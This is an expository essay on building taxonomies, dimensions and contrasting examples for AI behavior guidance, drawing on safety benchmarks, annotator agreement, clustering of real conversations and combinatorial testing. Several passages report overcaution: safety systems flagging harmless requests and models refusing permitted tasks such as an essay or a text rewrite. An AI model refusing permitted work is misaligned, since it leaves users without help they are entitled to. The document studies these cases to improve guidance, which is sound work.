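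In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) at Singapore's Government Technology Agency suggest keeping a fine distinction only when it supports a different way of dealing with the risk. They divide hateful content by severity, because discriminatory language may deserve a warning and outright hate speech an immediate ban. They divide specialized advice by field so that, for example, the developers of a biology tutor can skip the tests on medical advice.

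### A test for each distinction

For behavior examples, Goh and colleagues' rule can become a two-part test. A distinction stays only if it would change the right response and two people, working separately, would apply it the same way. The hotel can try this test on some candidate distinctions.

| Distinction | Changes the right response? | Would two clerks agree? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minibar charge or parking charge | No, one refund policy covers both | Yes | Merge |
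| Request for a key or question about a guest's whereabouts | Yes | Usually | Keep |
| Honest husband or impostor | Yes | No, the messages may be identical | Replace with "on the booking or not" |
| Joke about killing a noisy neighbor or a real threat | Yes | Often, with the whole conversation | Keep, and write an example of each |

Researchers usually measure this kind of agreement with Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for the matches that two people would get by chance:

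$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A high percentage of agreement can mean little when most messages are of one kind. For example, if two clerks each label 90% of messages "charges" and 10% "other", they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

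Published agreement figures vary widely. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, two annotators reached 0.82 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.84 on whether a proposed category was right. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because accepting or rejecting a proposed category is easier than choosing one from a full list. In *Why2Speak* (2026), two annotators sorted a system's contributions into types such as supplying data, correcting a fact or defining a concept, and their kappa was 0.23 once items marked "none" were set aside. One used "synthesis and reframing" for 36 of 120 items and the other for only 16. *Why2Speak* attributes the low agreement to the taxonomy and notes that an automatic labeler cannot be more reliable than the scheme it applies. The hotel therefore could not make up for vague categories by having a model do the sorting.

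Agreement also falls when the cases are difficult. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 on whether prompts are harmful, using prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. When people relabeled these prompts, 27.5% switched between harmful and safe. People writing guidance look for hard cases too, so they should expect figures closer to 0.55 than to the Arabic benchmark's. A high kappa can also come from a different task. Zeng and colleagues' 0.86 measures agreement between a model's scores for responses and human judgments, so it isn't evidence that people can tell 314 categories apart.

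*DisaBench* (2026) shows where the second part of the test can go wrong. Its annotators agreed well on which type of disability a prompt concerned (0.86 on alpha, a related measure), but much less on whether responses were harmful, where kappa averaged 0.31 and was 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure. Annotators tended to give their highest harm ratings to prompts that matched their own experience of disability. An author who dropped "pity" because people disagree about it could therefore be dropping a harm that only some people see. The two-person requirement is sound for descriptions of a case, such as who is writing and what they want. Where people agree on the description but disagree about the response, the document needs an example to show which answer its authors want.

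### Starting from a list or from data

A taxonomy can start from documents that set out what matters or from examples of what people have written. Zeng and colleagues started from laws and company policies, then checked three existing benchmarks against the resulting 45 mid-level categories. The most complete, SALAD-Bench, combines eight earlier benchmarks but covers only 32 of the 45. None of the three covers automated decision-making, such as deciding whether someone gets a loan, although rules in the EU, the US and China all address it.

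Lists based on regulations also have gaps. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticizes Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy for not specifying what risks might emerge outside the institutional frameworks it is based on. Harms that nobody has listed are a problem for any taxonomy.

Xie and colleagues combined the two approaches. They merged the categories of ten datasets, split the vague ones, and had GPT-4 sort the existing prompts into the resulting categories. Four of the researchers then read every prompt that GPT-4 had put under "Others" and decided whether to add or divide categories. They repeated this until all four agreed that no more changes were needed. Reading the prompts under "Others" is an easy way to find new categories, but it can only reveal topics that somebody has already written a prompt about.

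Kim, An and colleagues (2026) show in *KSAFE-MM* that good categories still need local examples. They adapted an English benchmark of text and images for Korea and found cultural content in only 8–10% of its items. So they kept their 11 categories and gathered new topics from lists of Korean social issues and Korean online communities, ending up with 533 topics. Guidance authors could keep "political content" as a category but look for examples in each country where people use the assistant.

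### What people ordinarily ask for

All of these lists concern harm, but most requests to an assistant are for help with everyday tasks, such as emails and spreadsheets. Researchers at AI companies have built taxonomies of these everyday requests from real conversations.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for this. A model first summarizes each conversation, for instance by stating the user's request. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings are close together. An algorithm called *k*-means then looks for *k* central points that make this total as small as possible:

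$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert x_i-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of conversation *i* and $\mu_j$ is the center of group *j*. Each conversation goes in the group with the nearest center. Claude names the groups and arranges them into a hierarchy, so nobody has to write the categories in advance. In a million Claude conversations, the largest broad category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Much smaller groups covered dream interpretation and Dungeons & Dragons.

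Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) chose the categories first in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and outside economists. A model sorted about a million conversations into 24 categories, which they grouped into seven topics. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80%. They also divided messages by purpose. In 49% of messages the user asked for information or advice, in 40% the user wanted the model to produce something, and in 11% the user expressed something without seeking either. This second division passes the first part of the test more easily than many topics do, because a user who asks what a good apology contains needs an explanation, while one who asks for an apology to send to her sister needs the text.

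*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) lists 3,307 values that Claude expressed, such as transparency and healthy boundaries, in about 308,000 conversations that involved some subjective judgment. It groups them as practical, epistemic, social, protective or personal. Only the protective values correspond closely to a list of hazards. Inclusion in the list doesn't mean that anyone approved a value, and a few, such as dominance and amorality, seem to come mostly from users getting around Claude's safeguards. The list could help an author notice values that no example involves, but the author still has to decide what the model should do about them.

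### What clustering misses

Clustering favors common cases. Most of the hotel's messages are disputes over charges, so if it uses *k*-means to form four groups, it may get minibar, parking, city tax and everything else. This is because splitting a huge group can reduce the total distance more than separating a handful of emergencies. Clio also discards very small groups to protect privacy, so a rare situation may never appear in its results.

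The groups also depend on similarity of meaning, and requests with similar meanings can need different responses. Two requests for a key may have nearly identical embeddings even if only one of the writers is on the booking. A parking dispute and a minibar dispute can also land in separate groups even though the same refund policy settles both.

Clusters can differ a lot from categories that people chose, as they did for Ghosh and colleagues' prompts. They ran *k*-means on embeddings of the prompts and had GPT-4 name the 13 clusters. It used "violent crimes" twice and "intellectual property" twice, which leaves at most 11 distinct names for a benchmark with 12 hazards, so at least one hazard has no cluster named after it. Clusters are good for finding requests an author hadn't thought of, but someone still has to apply the two-part test to each of them.

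### What a list of harms leaves out

Harmless requests that look harmful are the most obvious omission. Using Clio, Anthropic found that its safety systems had sometimes flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons and job seekers' own résumés. AILuminate's rules allow some content that sounds dangerous, such as a story in which one bank robber encourages another. But a model that refuses to write the scene doesn't violate the standard either, and Maple and colleagues concede that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". Vidgen and colleagues had harmless prompts that could have tested for needless refusals, but they lacked the resources to judge the responses.

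They also left out prompts whose danger depends on context. One of their examples is a question about what games 15-year-old boys like, which could come from a parent buying a present or from a predator. Guidance needs an example of such a question, because most of the people asking it will be parents.

Honesty is largely missing too. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to check whether a response gives advice and includes a disclaimer, but not whether it is accurate. If a guest asks which of his pills he can take together, a wrong answer with a disclaimer would pass under this hazard. The rule makes scoring easier, but an example used in guidance also has to be accurate.

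*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes a taxonomy from Brahman and colleagues (2024) that covers more of the reasons a model should not simply do as asked. Its five kinds of request are incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate, humanizing and unsafe, and only the last is about safety. At the hotel, "cancel my room" without a name is incomplete, so the assistant should ask for the name. "Listen to the noise next door" is unsupported if the assistant handles only text, so it should say that it cannot hear anything.

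Tone and conflicting instructions need their own categories. Telling a frantic husband that his message is important to the hotel is a bad response, though it breaks no hazard rule. The request to HaikuBot for three haiku when the developer allowed one would also be hard to place among AILuminate's twelve hazards. An author who starts from that list could add separate tags for needless refusal, accuracy, tone, missing information and conflicting instructions. The husband's message would then be tagged for tone as well as for keys and emergencies, and the example would have to show what the assistant writes to him while a porter goes up to room 412.

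## Choosing the dimensions that change the right answer

Suppose someone can't get into an online account and asks an AI model for help. A taxonomy would probably put all such messages in one category, account access, but they don't all deserve the same answer. A woman who has forgotten the password to her own email needs the recovery steps. A man who wants to read his girlfriend's messages shouldn't get any help with that. A workplace IT assistant that can reset passwords has to find out who is asking before it resets one. An author who wants a few examples to span this category has to work out which differences between the messages matter. Here are four candidates:

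| Dimension | Levels |
|---|---|
| Owner of the account, according to the user | The user; the user's child; the user's partner |
| Stated reason | None; a forgotten password; a worry about safety |
| Deployment | General assistant; phone maker's support chat; workplace IT helper |
| Help wanted | An explanation; steps to follow; an action the model takes with a tool |

### Changing one thing at a time

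To test whether a dimension matters, an author can write a case, decide on the right response, then change only that dimension's level and decide again. If the right response changes, the dimension matters. This works better than discussing dimensions in the abstract, where almost any detail can sound important.

For example, a man tells a phone maker's support chat that he has forgotten the password to his own account and asks how to recover it. The model should give him the official recovery steps. A reasonable policy might treat some changes to a single detail of this case as follows.

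| Change | Right response | Different? |
|---|---|---|
| The account is his partner's | Give steps that the partner has to complete, using a code sent to her phone | Yes |
| He gives no reason | The same steps | No |
| He thinks a stranger has got in | Sign out all other devices first, then change the password | Yes |
| He is using a general assistant | The same steps, less specific to his phone | Barely |
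| He wants the model to do the reset | Check that he is the owner, then send the link | Yes |

The author has to decide what counts as a change in the right answer, because the wording of a good answer nearly always shifts a little from case to case. A sensible threshold for guidance is whether the model does something different, such as declining, asking a question, or taking an extra precaution.

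"None" and "forgotten password" should be separate levels, even though the row in which he gives no reason seems to show that they could be merged. The reason matters when the account is his partner's. If she has forgotten her password and is sitting next to him, the model can give them the steps. If he gives no reason, the model should say only that his partner can recover the account herself.

In symbols, let $r(a,z)$ be the right response when a dimension is at level $a$ and all the other dimensions are at the levels $z$. The dimension matters if

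$$r(a,z)\neq r(b,z)\quad\text{for at least one pair } a,b \text{ and one } z$$

Two levels $a$ and $b$ of a dimension can merge only if $r(a,z)=r(b,z)$ for every setting $z$ of the other dimensions. A dimension is therefore worth keeping if changing its level changes the right response for even one $z$, so finding one $z$ where the response stays the same doesn't justify dropping it.

Chen, Poon and colleagues (2004), in *On the Identification of Categories and Choices for Specification-Based Test Case Generation*, call two levels *combinable* if swapping one for the other never affects which of the program's rules applies, so the two can be merged. They studied the mistakes software testers make when they pick dimensions and levels without a procedure, and several other kinds of mistake they define also occur in guidance. One is a *composite* level, which is too broad and needs splitting.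 "Worry about safety" is composite because it covers situations that need different responses. A man whose partner has gone missing after talking about suicide should contact the emergency services at once, while a man who thinks a hacker has taken over his partner's account should tell her to secure it.

A taxonomy can also lack a whole dimension, which shows when two cases in the same cell have different right answers. If one level is "child", a parent who wants to get into a 7-year-old's account is in the same cell as one who wants to get into a 17-year-old's, although the older child has a much stronger claim to privacy. The author could add the child's age as a dimension or split "child" into two levels.

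Chen and colleagues could assume that the specification settles the right output for every input. Guidance writers usually have no such specification, because they are still deciding what the right answers are. They need people to judge the cases, and it matters which people they ask.

### Asking lawyers what decides their answer

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure for choosing these dimensions in *Case Repositories*, with a grant from OpenAI, and tried it on legal advice. They began with 33 "seed" cases, which were questions a member of the public might ask a chatbot. Many came from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice. In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly lawyers, in groups of three or four.

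The experts saw the cases alongside five standard types of response: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cites relevant laws, and a follow-up question. Each expert said which types were appropriate, meaning they would have no concerns about a member of the public reading them. They explained which features of the case had affected their choice, and the researchers recorded these features as dimensions. This is easier for lawyers than listing everything that matters in legal advice, because they are defending a choice about a particular question.

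In one seed case, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of users across the United States asks what the company's legal strategy should include. The games are free but sell extras, show ads, and collect user data that the company sells, as its terms of service disclose. The experts identified five dimensions:

- where the company operates, since only some states have privacy laws
- whether the ad providers also collect data
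- whether any users are minors
- what kind of data the company collects
- how it words its terms of service

Feng and colleagues then used GPT-4 to write new cases. Their prompt takes a starting case, a dimension and the number of variants to write, *n*. A larger *n* divides the dimension more finely. With *n* = 3 and the dimension of ad providers' data collection, GPT-4 wrote one case in which the providers collect no data, one in which they collect it but keep it to themselves, and one in which they collect it and share it with the company.

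These are good levels because a lawyer would want to know which one applies, and few business owners would think to mention it. But the variants change more than the level. The original owner asked what the legal strategy should include, whereas all three new owners ask specifically about privacy, advertising rules and consent. In the second variant, the company also "clearly" communicates its data sales in its terms of service, which touches on another of the experts' five dimensions. If people judged that variant differently from the others, the word "clearly" could be part of the reason. For guidance, it would be safer to have the model write only the sentence that changes and to copy the rest word for word.

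In the last step, members of the public rate the five types of response to each case from 1 to 5 for how appropriate they are, how likely they are to harm the rater, and how likely they are to harm others who ask the same question. The raters can also correct cases that make no sense. Feng and colleagues point out that a case makes a weak precedent if people don't care much about the outcome or if it lacks key details. They give no ratings for the three variants, so the paper shows how to find plausible dimensions but not whether this one changes the right response.

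### Twenty-five dimensions, not all of them usable

*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) later gave a fuller account of the workshops. It reports seven workshops instead of six, and seven types of response instead of five. It lists 25 dimensions in four groups: the user, the query, the AI's capabilities, and the effects on the user and other people.

Some of these can be used directly in examples. The user's location can change which law applies, and a user who can't afford to travel needs different suggestions from one who can. The capabilities, which include accuracy, confidentiality and accountability, are harder to use because they are mostly the same for every case put to a given model. An author can't put a confidential chat next to a non-confidential one if the product offers only one kind. These considerations support a general rule, for example that the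 model should warn users that a court can order the release of their chats.

The experts also disagreed about the right responses. None of them chose the content warning, and few chose to have the model recommend actions. Most preferred something in between, such as giving relevant information. Those who used AI more often were more open to detailed, tailored answers. The results of the single-change test therefore depend on the judge. A lawyer who thinks a chatbot should refuse all legal questions will find that no dimension changes the right response, so an author should test each dimension with several judges and look closely at any dimension that matters to only some judges.

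Standards for the model can also change. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) tested 23 chatbots released since 2023 and argues that companies have changed popular models to refuse less and help more. A dimension that once separated a refusal from a general answer may now separate two kinds of detailed advice. Lawyers who reviewed some of the transcripts found that the chatbots often gave poor advice, partly because they didn't ask for relevant facts.

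One example from the workshops in University of Washington's *To Advise or Not to Advise?* is a person charged with drunk driving who is also a recipient of DACA, a US program that protects some people who arrived in the country as children from deportation. A conviction could lead to deportation, so immigration status could completely change the strategy for a plea bargain. The article calls it unrealistic to expect a chatbot to ask about DACA every time someone mentions drunk driving. That seems too pessimistic for current models, which can easily add one question about immigration status. A dimension like this needs a third level besides "yes" and "no", for when the user hasn't said. That level is probably the most common, and the right response to it may be to ask.

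### Whether experts should choose

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, objects to giving experts this role. He wrote the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the Washington team. He cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases have infinitely many similarities and differences, so reasoning from precedent requires some idea of which similarities are relevant. In *Case Repositories*, the experts alone supply that idea. The language model varies only what they already consider important, and groups not represented among them have no influence on the list.

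Caputo would drop the expert step. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would generate many different applications of them, and people would judge these and explain their reasons. Over time, the relevant similarities might emerge from the judgments.

His objection is good, but his alternative suits a large collection of cases much better than a few dozen examples. He acknowledges that a model might need cases covering almost every possibility to infer the dimensions by itself. The public is also unlikely to find some dimensions. Most people asked to judge the drunk-driving case would not know that immigration status affects a plea bargain. But a parent might have told the lawyers that it matters how hard the mobile game pushes children to spend money. It seems best to let both groups propose dimensions and then measure which ones affect people's judgments.

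Sociologists have a method for this kind of measurement, the *factorial vignette survey*, which Peter Rossi and his colleagues developed. Respondents read short descriptions of a person or situation and rate each one, for instance for how fair a salary is. The researchers assign the details at random, so that the same description may mention a man or a woman, with more or less education. They can then estimate the effect of each detail with a regression such as

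$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\sum_k \beta_k x_{ijk}+u_i+e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the rating that respondent *i* gives to description *j*, and $x_{ijk}$ is 1 if the description contains detail *k* and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the average effect of that detail on the rating, $u_i$ accounts for some respondents rating more generously than others, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. Respondents don't have to know or say which detail influenced them. This is an advantage over workshops, where people may give respectable reasons for judgments they made on other grounds.

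The averages can mislead, though. Suppose that stating a safety worry makes people one point more willing to let a model help with a child's account, one point less willing for a partner's account, where they suspect jealousy, and no more or less willing for the user's own. If the three kinds of owner are equally common in the survey, the average effect is zero, and the stated reason looks irrelevant even though it matters in two cases out of three. Researchers can avoid this by adding terms for particular combinations to the regression, but they then need more ratings. They also still have to choose which details to vary, so they can use a survey to reject a proposed dimension but not to find one that nobody proposed.

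### Finding dimensions in the document itself

An author without the budget for workshops or surveys can start with the text of the guidance. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) shows how to do this for software. Its "categories" are dimensions and its "choices" are levels.

The tester first divides the program into functions that can be tested separately, then lists each function's *parameters* (the inputs it receives) and *environment conditions* (relevant facts about the system when the function runs). Next, the tester reads the specification and marks every phrase that describes how the function's behavior depends on a characteristic. Each characteristic becomes a dimension, and the tester divides it into levels whose members should all be equally good for testing.

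Their example is a command that finds every line in a file that contains a given pattern. The specification says that a pattern containing a blank must be in quotation marks, and that a quotation mark inside a pattern must be typed twice. The tester gets three dimensions from these two rules: whether the pattern is in quotation marks, whether it contains blanks, and whether it contains quotation marks. The number of times the pattern occurs in the file is an environment condition.

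The same kind of reading works on guidance. Suppose a phone maker's document says, "Help parents manage young children's accounts, but never help anyone get into another adult's account." Marking the phrases gives two dimensions, the user's relation to the owner and the owner's age. It also shows that the sentence doesn't cover teenagers. Ostrand and Balcer report that testers often find ambiguous, contradictory or missing descriptions at this stage, before running any tests. An author who finds one can correct the rule instead of writing an example to make up for it.

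Levels can also come from other sources, such as experience of where errors tend to occur. For a program that sorts a list, the paper suggests lists of length 0, 1, 2 to 100, and over 100. If the tester knows that the program sets aside memory in blocks of 256, lists just below, at and above that length are also worth testing. Similarly, if the phone maker's parental controls stop working when a child turns 13, examples about a 12-year-old and a 13-year-old will be more informative than two about "a child".

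The method's weakness is that a document mentions only what its writers thought of. Ostrand and Balcer advise testers to consider characteristics that the specification doesn't mention, such as whether the file contains any text. The lawyers' workshops are useful because they can also bring up characteristics missing from the documents.

### User types and what the model can see

The kind of person asking seems like an obvious dimension. Version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark has three personas (typical, malicious and vulnerable users), and version 1.0 has two. Vidgen and colleagues define personas as detailed, semi-fictional representations of users, though they admit that few people are simply malicious or simply vulnerable.

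Personas help people write varied test prompts, but they aren't a useful dimension for examples when they don't change the text. The model may receive the same words from two different personas, just as the worried husband and the dangerous one may say the same thing at the hotel's front desk. This is why the first dimension in the table is the owner "according to the user". The lawyers had a similar concern, and one asked how far an AI should assume that the facts in a user's story are true.

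Personas are more useful after the author has drafted a response, when the author can check that it is acceptable for each kind of person who might plausibly have sent the message. For example, either a helpful husband or a controlling one could have written, "My partner is locked out of her phone account, how do I get in?" Replying that the partner can reset the password herself with a code sent to her phone helps the helpful husband and gives little to the controlling one, unless he has her phone. That possibility might be a reason to add a question or a warning.

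### Examples that don't show which fact mattered

Even an example with the right answer may not teach the right lesson. Caputo mentions the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a father who takes off his hat before entering a church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from this whether it matters which hand his father used or how slowly he moved.

Mowshowitz similarly complains that examples in OpenAI's Model Spec are overdetermined, as he had about an earlier version in 2025. In one pair, the first example involved insulting a user who had explicitly asked for it, and the second involved insulting a coworker. The examples differ both in who the target is and in whether the target asked to be insulted, so a reader can't tell which difference explains the different answers. A third example in which a coworker has asked for a roast at his own leaving party would help.

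Under the single-change test, an answer is overdetermined if no single change to the case would alter it. Suppose a jealous man asks a general assistant to use a tool to break into his girlfriend's account and copy her messages. The model should refuse, and it should still refuse if he wants only the steps or gives no reason. Readers surely knew already that this combination is bad, and the case doesn't teach them what the model should do when only one of these facts is present.

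A better choice would be two cases that differ in one fact and have different right answers:

| Case | Right response |
|---|---|
| "My partner forgot her password and she's here with me. What are the steps?" | Give the steps for her to follow |
| "My partner doesn't know I'm doing this. What are the steps?" | Decline, and say that only she can recover the account |

Even here, the second message changes whether she is present and whether she knows, and it also leaves out the forgotten password. To vary only her knowledge, the second message should read, "My partner forgot her password, but she doesn't know I'm doing this. What are the steps?" An author can easily change two things by accident, and should compare such pairs line by line.

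Contrasting cases show how a different situation would change the answer, which the Model Spec's usual format of one prompt with a good and a bad response doesn't do. But they take up twice as much of a small set. A shorter option is to keep one case and add a sentence to its explanation, such as "If she had asked him to do this, the model should give the steps."

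## Combining dimensions and removing impossible combinations

Requests for help with a locked account vary along four dimensions: whose account it is, what reason the user gives, where the model is deployed, and what help the user wants. Each dimension has three levels, so covering every combination would take 81 examples on one fairly narrow topic.

### How fast the cells multiply

The number of cells is the product of the numbers of levels. With $N$ dimensions, of which dimension $i$ has $v_i$ levels, it is

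$$C=\prod_{i=1}^{N}v_i$$

Four dimensions with three levels each give 3⁴ = 81 cells, and ten give 3¹⁰ = 59,049. At ten minutes per example, the larger set would take one person almost five years of full-time work.

Tools and conversation history add many more combinations because each is several dimensions. A model either has a given tool or doesn't, so tools are like the on-off cockpit buttons that *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses to explain the problem. With *k* buttons there are 2ᵏ settings, so five tools give 32. If the user has sent five earlier messages, and each was off topic, on topic but unimportant, or important to the answer, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible histories. Combining both with the 81 cells gives 81 × 32 × 243 = 629,856 cells.

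Even this leaves out the model's own replies. Vidgen and colleagues used only single prompts in version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark. They describe longer conversations as "a garden of forking paths", since each new message has to fit the model's last reply.

### Multiplying fragments by templates

The same benchmark combines 725 sentence fragments with 32 templates to produce 43,090 prompts. Safety experts wrote the fragments, and two other experts checked each one. They include 550 activities, such as "run an online scam", and 175 viewpoints. The templates belong to 13 types of interaction. For example, the scam fragment could become a request for instructions ("How do I run an online scam?"), a statement of intent, or a confession ("I once tried to run an online scam").

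The type of interaction would also be a good dimension for guidance, because someone who confesses to a past scam needs a different response from someone who wants instructions for one. Other parts of the multiplication would be less useful. For malicious users, the team wrote 65 fragments about hate and 65 about child sexual exploitation. The hate fragments produced 26,530 prompts and the others produced 1,330, because some hate templates insert the names of protected groups. As a result, hate makes up 63% of the benchmark.

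Test makers can use that repetition to check whether a model protects some groups less than others. If the same prompts were used as examples in guidance, most would have the same right answer. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that their templates lack diversity. Repeated wording can mislead readers and models about what matters.

The benchmark has three personas and seven hazards, but only 14 of the 21 possible pairs have any prompts. For example, it has no prompts from a malicious user about suicide, although someone might want to drive another person to it. The rule of one hazard per prompt also excluded combinations of hazards, such as terrorism with weapons of mass destruction.

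### Sampling from millions of value conflicts

Another way to find difficult cases is to combine values that a model should respect but can't always satisfy together. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, did this with the 3,307 values that Anthropic researchers had found in Claude's conversations. The number of possible pairs is

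$$\binom{3307}{2}=\frac{3307\times 3306}{2}=5{,}466{,}471$$

and there are about 6 billion possible triples. The team sampled 150,000 pairs at random, about 2.7% of the total. Each value appears in about 91 of those pairs on average, but any particular pair had only about a 1 in 36 chance of being in the sample. A sample like this is good for estimating how often conflicts cause trouble. It is much less useful to an author who wants to check one conflict, such as honesty against kindness.

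Some of the missing pairs are nearly duplicates. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* describes using a language model to merge very similar labels, which cut a list of 3,302 values to 2,940. This removes about a fifth of the pairs but leaves 4.3 million.

For each sampled pair of values, a model wrote a user's question that forces a trade-off, then two more versions, one leaning strongly towards each value. In one scenario, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will save 50% on IT costs. Three versions of 150,000 questions would make 450,000, and over 410,000 remained after the team removed refusals and incomplete attempts.

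Twelve models from four companies answered the questions. For each of the two values, every answer got a score from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favor). The disagreement on question $x$ is the larger of the two standard deviations:

$$D(x)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\mathrm{SD}\bigl(r^{v}_{1},\dots,r^{v}_{12}\bigr)$$

Here $r^{v}_{i}$ is model $i$'s score for value $v$. Zhang and colleagues treated 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which means at least two models' scores were three or more points apart. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

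### What the conflicts revealed about the Model Spec

The team then checked five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 decided by majority vote whether each response complied. One of these judges, o3, was also among the five models being checked. A response failed if the judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell. Each row below is based on 1,000 scenarios.

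| Scenarios | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When Zhang and colleagues divided the last group by how much the models disagreed, the share in which all five models failed rose from 0.7% where disagreement was low to 9.7% where it was high. They focus on these failures because if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies the rules.

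Reading such scenarios revealed several kinds of problems. The Spec told models to assume the best intentions, but it also restricted dangerous information. When a user asked for something risky that had legitimate research uses, a model could break a rule whether it helped or refused. In another scenario, an internet company asked whether to charge poorer regions less. One model emphasized fairness and another the business, and the judges found that both had violated the rule about keeping an objective point of view, though it is hard to say what an objective answer would have been.

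The Spec also had gaps that compliance scores didn't show. When a user wanted to build a weapon for self-defense, all the models refused and were rated compliant. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and some offered nothing, but the Spec gave no basis for preferring the more helpful refusals. An example could easily fix this.

Readers can misapply an example. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think the refusals violated the Spec, partly because its tobacco example has the model write the business plan without moralizing. The comparison seems weak, because a tobacco business plan doesn't have to say anything false. Still, these researchers studied the Spec closely, so if they read the example that way, it probably doesn't make clear enough which facts mattered.

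The percentages depend heavily on the judges, whose agreement was only moderate (0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters). If one judge's objection had been enough, the 9.7% would have been 49.4%. Some of the judges' disputes are good candidates for new examples. In one case, a user wanted her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis, and the model declined. One judge thought the Spec allowed the model to push back, while another thought the user was entitled to have her own text transformed.

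Zhang and colleagues also caution that the values came from Claude's conversations, that Claude models did most of the judging of disagreement, and that models can differ for reasons unrelated to a spec. Even where disagreement was highest, at least one model passed in about 90% of scenarios, so most of these conflicts had an acceptable answer. OpenAI has since rewritten the Spec, and some of the contradictions may be gone.

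### Testing every pair in a short list

A short list of values has few enough pairs to cover them all without sampling. Five values make 10 pairs, and ten make 45. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) presents ConflictScope, a system that generates scenarios for each pair in any set of values and keeps only the scenarios that are realistic and involve a genuine conflict.

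In one scenario from Liu and colleagues, a 74-year-old woman in a nursing home has terminal cancer but believes that medication will help. Her daughter asks a chatbot whether to tell her the truth. Honesty favors advising the daughter to tell her and explaining how, while harmlessness favors concentrating on the woman's comfort. Models supported protective values such as harmlessness more often when choosing between set answers than in open conversation, where they shifted towards personal values such as the user's autonomy. Adding a detailed ranking of values to the models' instructions brought their behavior 14% closer to that ranking.

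This approach suits guidance better than a random sample of millions of pairs. The five core values in OpenAI's October 2026 rewrite make only ten pairs, so ten examples could show each pair in conflict. But one example per pair is too few when the values are so broad. Honesty and care conflict over both a terminal diagnosis and a friend's bad novel, and the right balance may differ between the two cases.

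An author can also choose only the pairs that seem most opposed. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses ten values from psychology but tests only 12 of the 45 pairs, such as self-direction against security, with three scenarios each. It leaves out benevolence (care for people close to you) against universalism (care for everyone), although they conflict when a manager wants help getting his nephew hired.

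### Impossible, rare and irrelevant combinations

Some combinations don't need an example. Software testers call a rule that excludes a combination a *constraint*. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) gives Linux with Internet Explorer as an example of an excluded combination. It distinguishes *hard* constraints, which rule out tests that couldn't run, from *soft* ones, which rule out tests that someone thinks aren't worth running. For behavior examples, soft constraints need dividing again, because a rare combination can still be relevant to the answer.

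| Combination | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | This is the user's first message, and he gave his reason in an earlier one | Remove it |
| Rare | An employee asks the workplace IT helper about her child's account | Keep it on a list, and write an example if a mistake would be serious |
| Irrelevant to the answer | The account is the user's own, and he either forgot the password or gives no reason | Write one example for both |

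Sometimes a whole dimension doesn't apply. For example, a dimension for the child's age has no meaning when the account belongs to the user's partner. Wu and colleagues describe two solutions, adding a "not applicable" level or merging the two dimensions into one. The merged dimension could have the levels "user", "partner", "younger child" and "teenager".

Nobody has to inspect every cell to find exclusions. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, checks pairs of levels instead, as part of a method for mapping complicated policy problems. The number of pairs is

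$$\sum_{i<j}v_i v_j$$

which is 54 for the locked account and 405 for ten such dimensions, compared with 59,049 cells. Excluding one pair removes every cell that contains it. If the author excludes a child's account with the workplace IT helper, the other two dimensions can still vary in 3 × 3 = 9 ways, so nine cells go and 72 remain.

Ritchey (2022) reports in *General Morphological Analysis* that such checks can remove 90% or even 99% of combinations. Even a 99% cut would leave about 590 of the 59,049 combinations, so these checks alone won't reduce the work to a few dozen examples.

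### When a rare case gets called impossible

Excluding children's accounts from the workplace helper removes a situation that is possible. The helper can't reset these accounts, because a company's IT department doesn't manage them, but an employee can still ask about one. Suppose a mother learns at work that a stranger has taken over her son's gaming account and is writing to his friends, and she asks the IT helper because its chat is already open. The model should tell her that it can't reset the account and direct her to the gaming company's recovery page.

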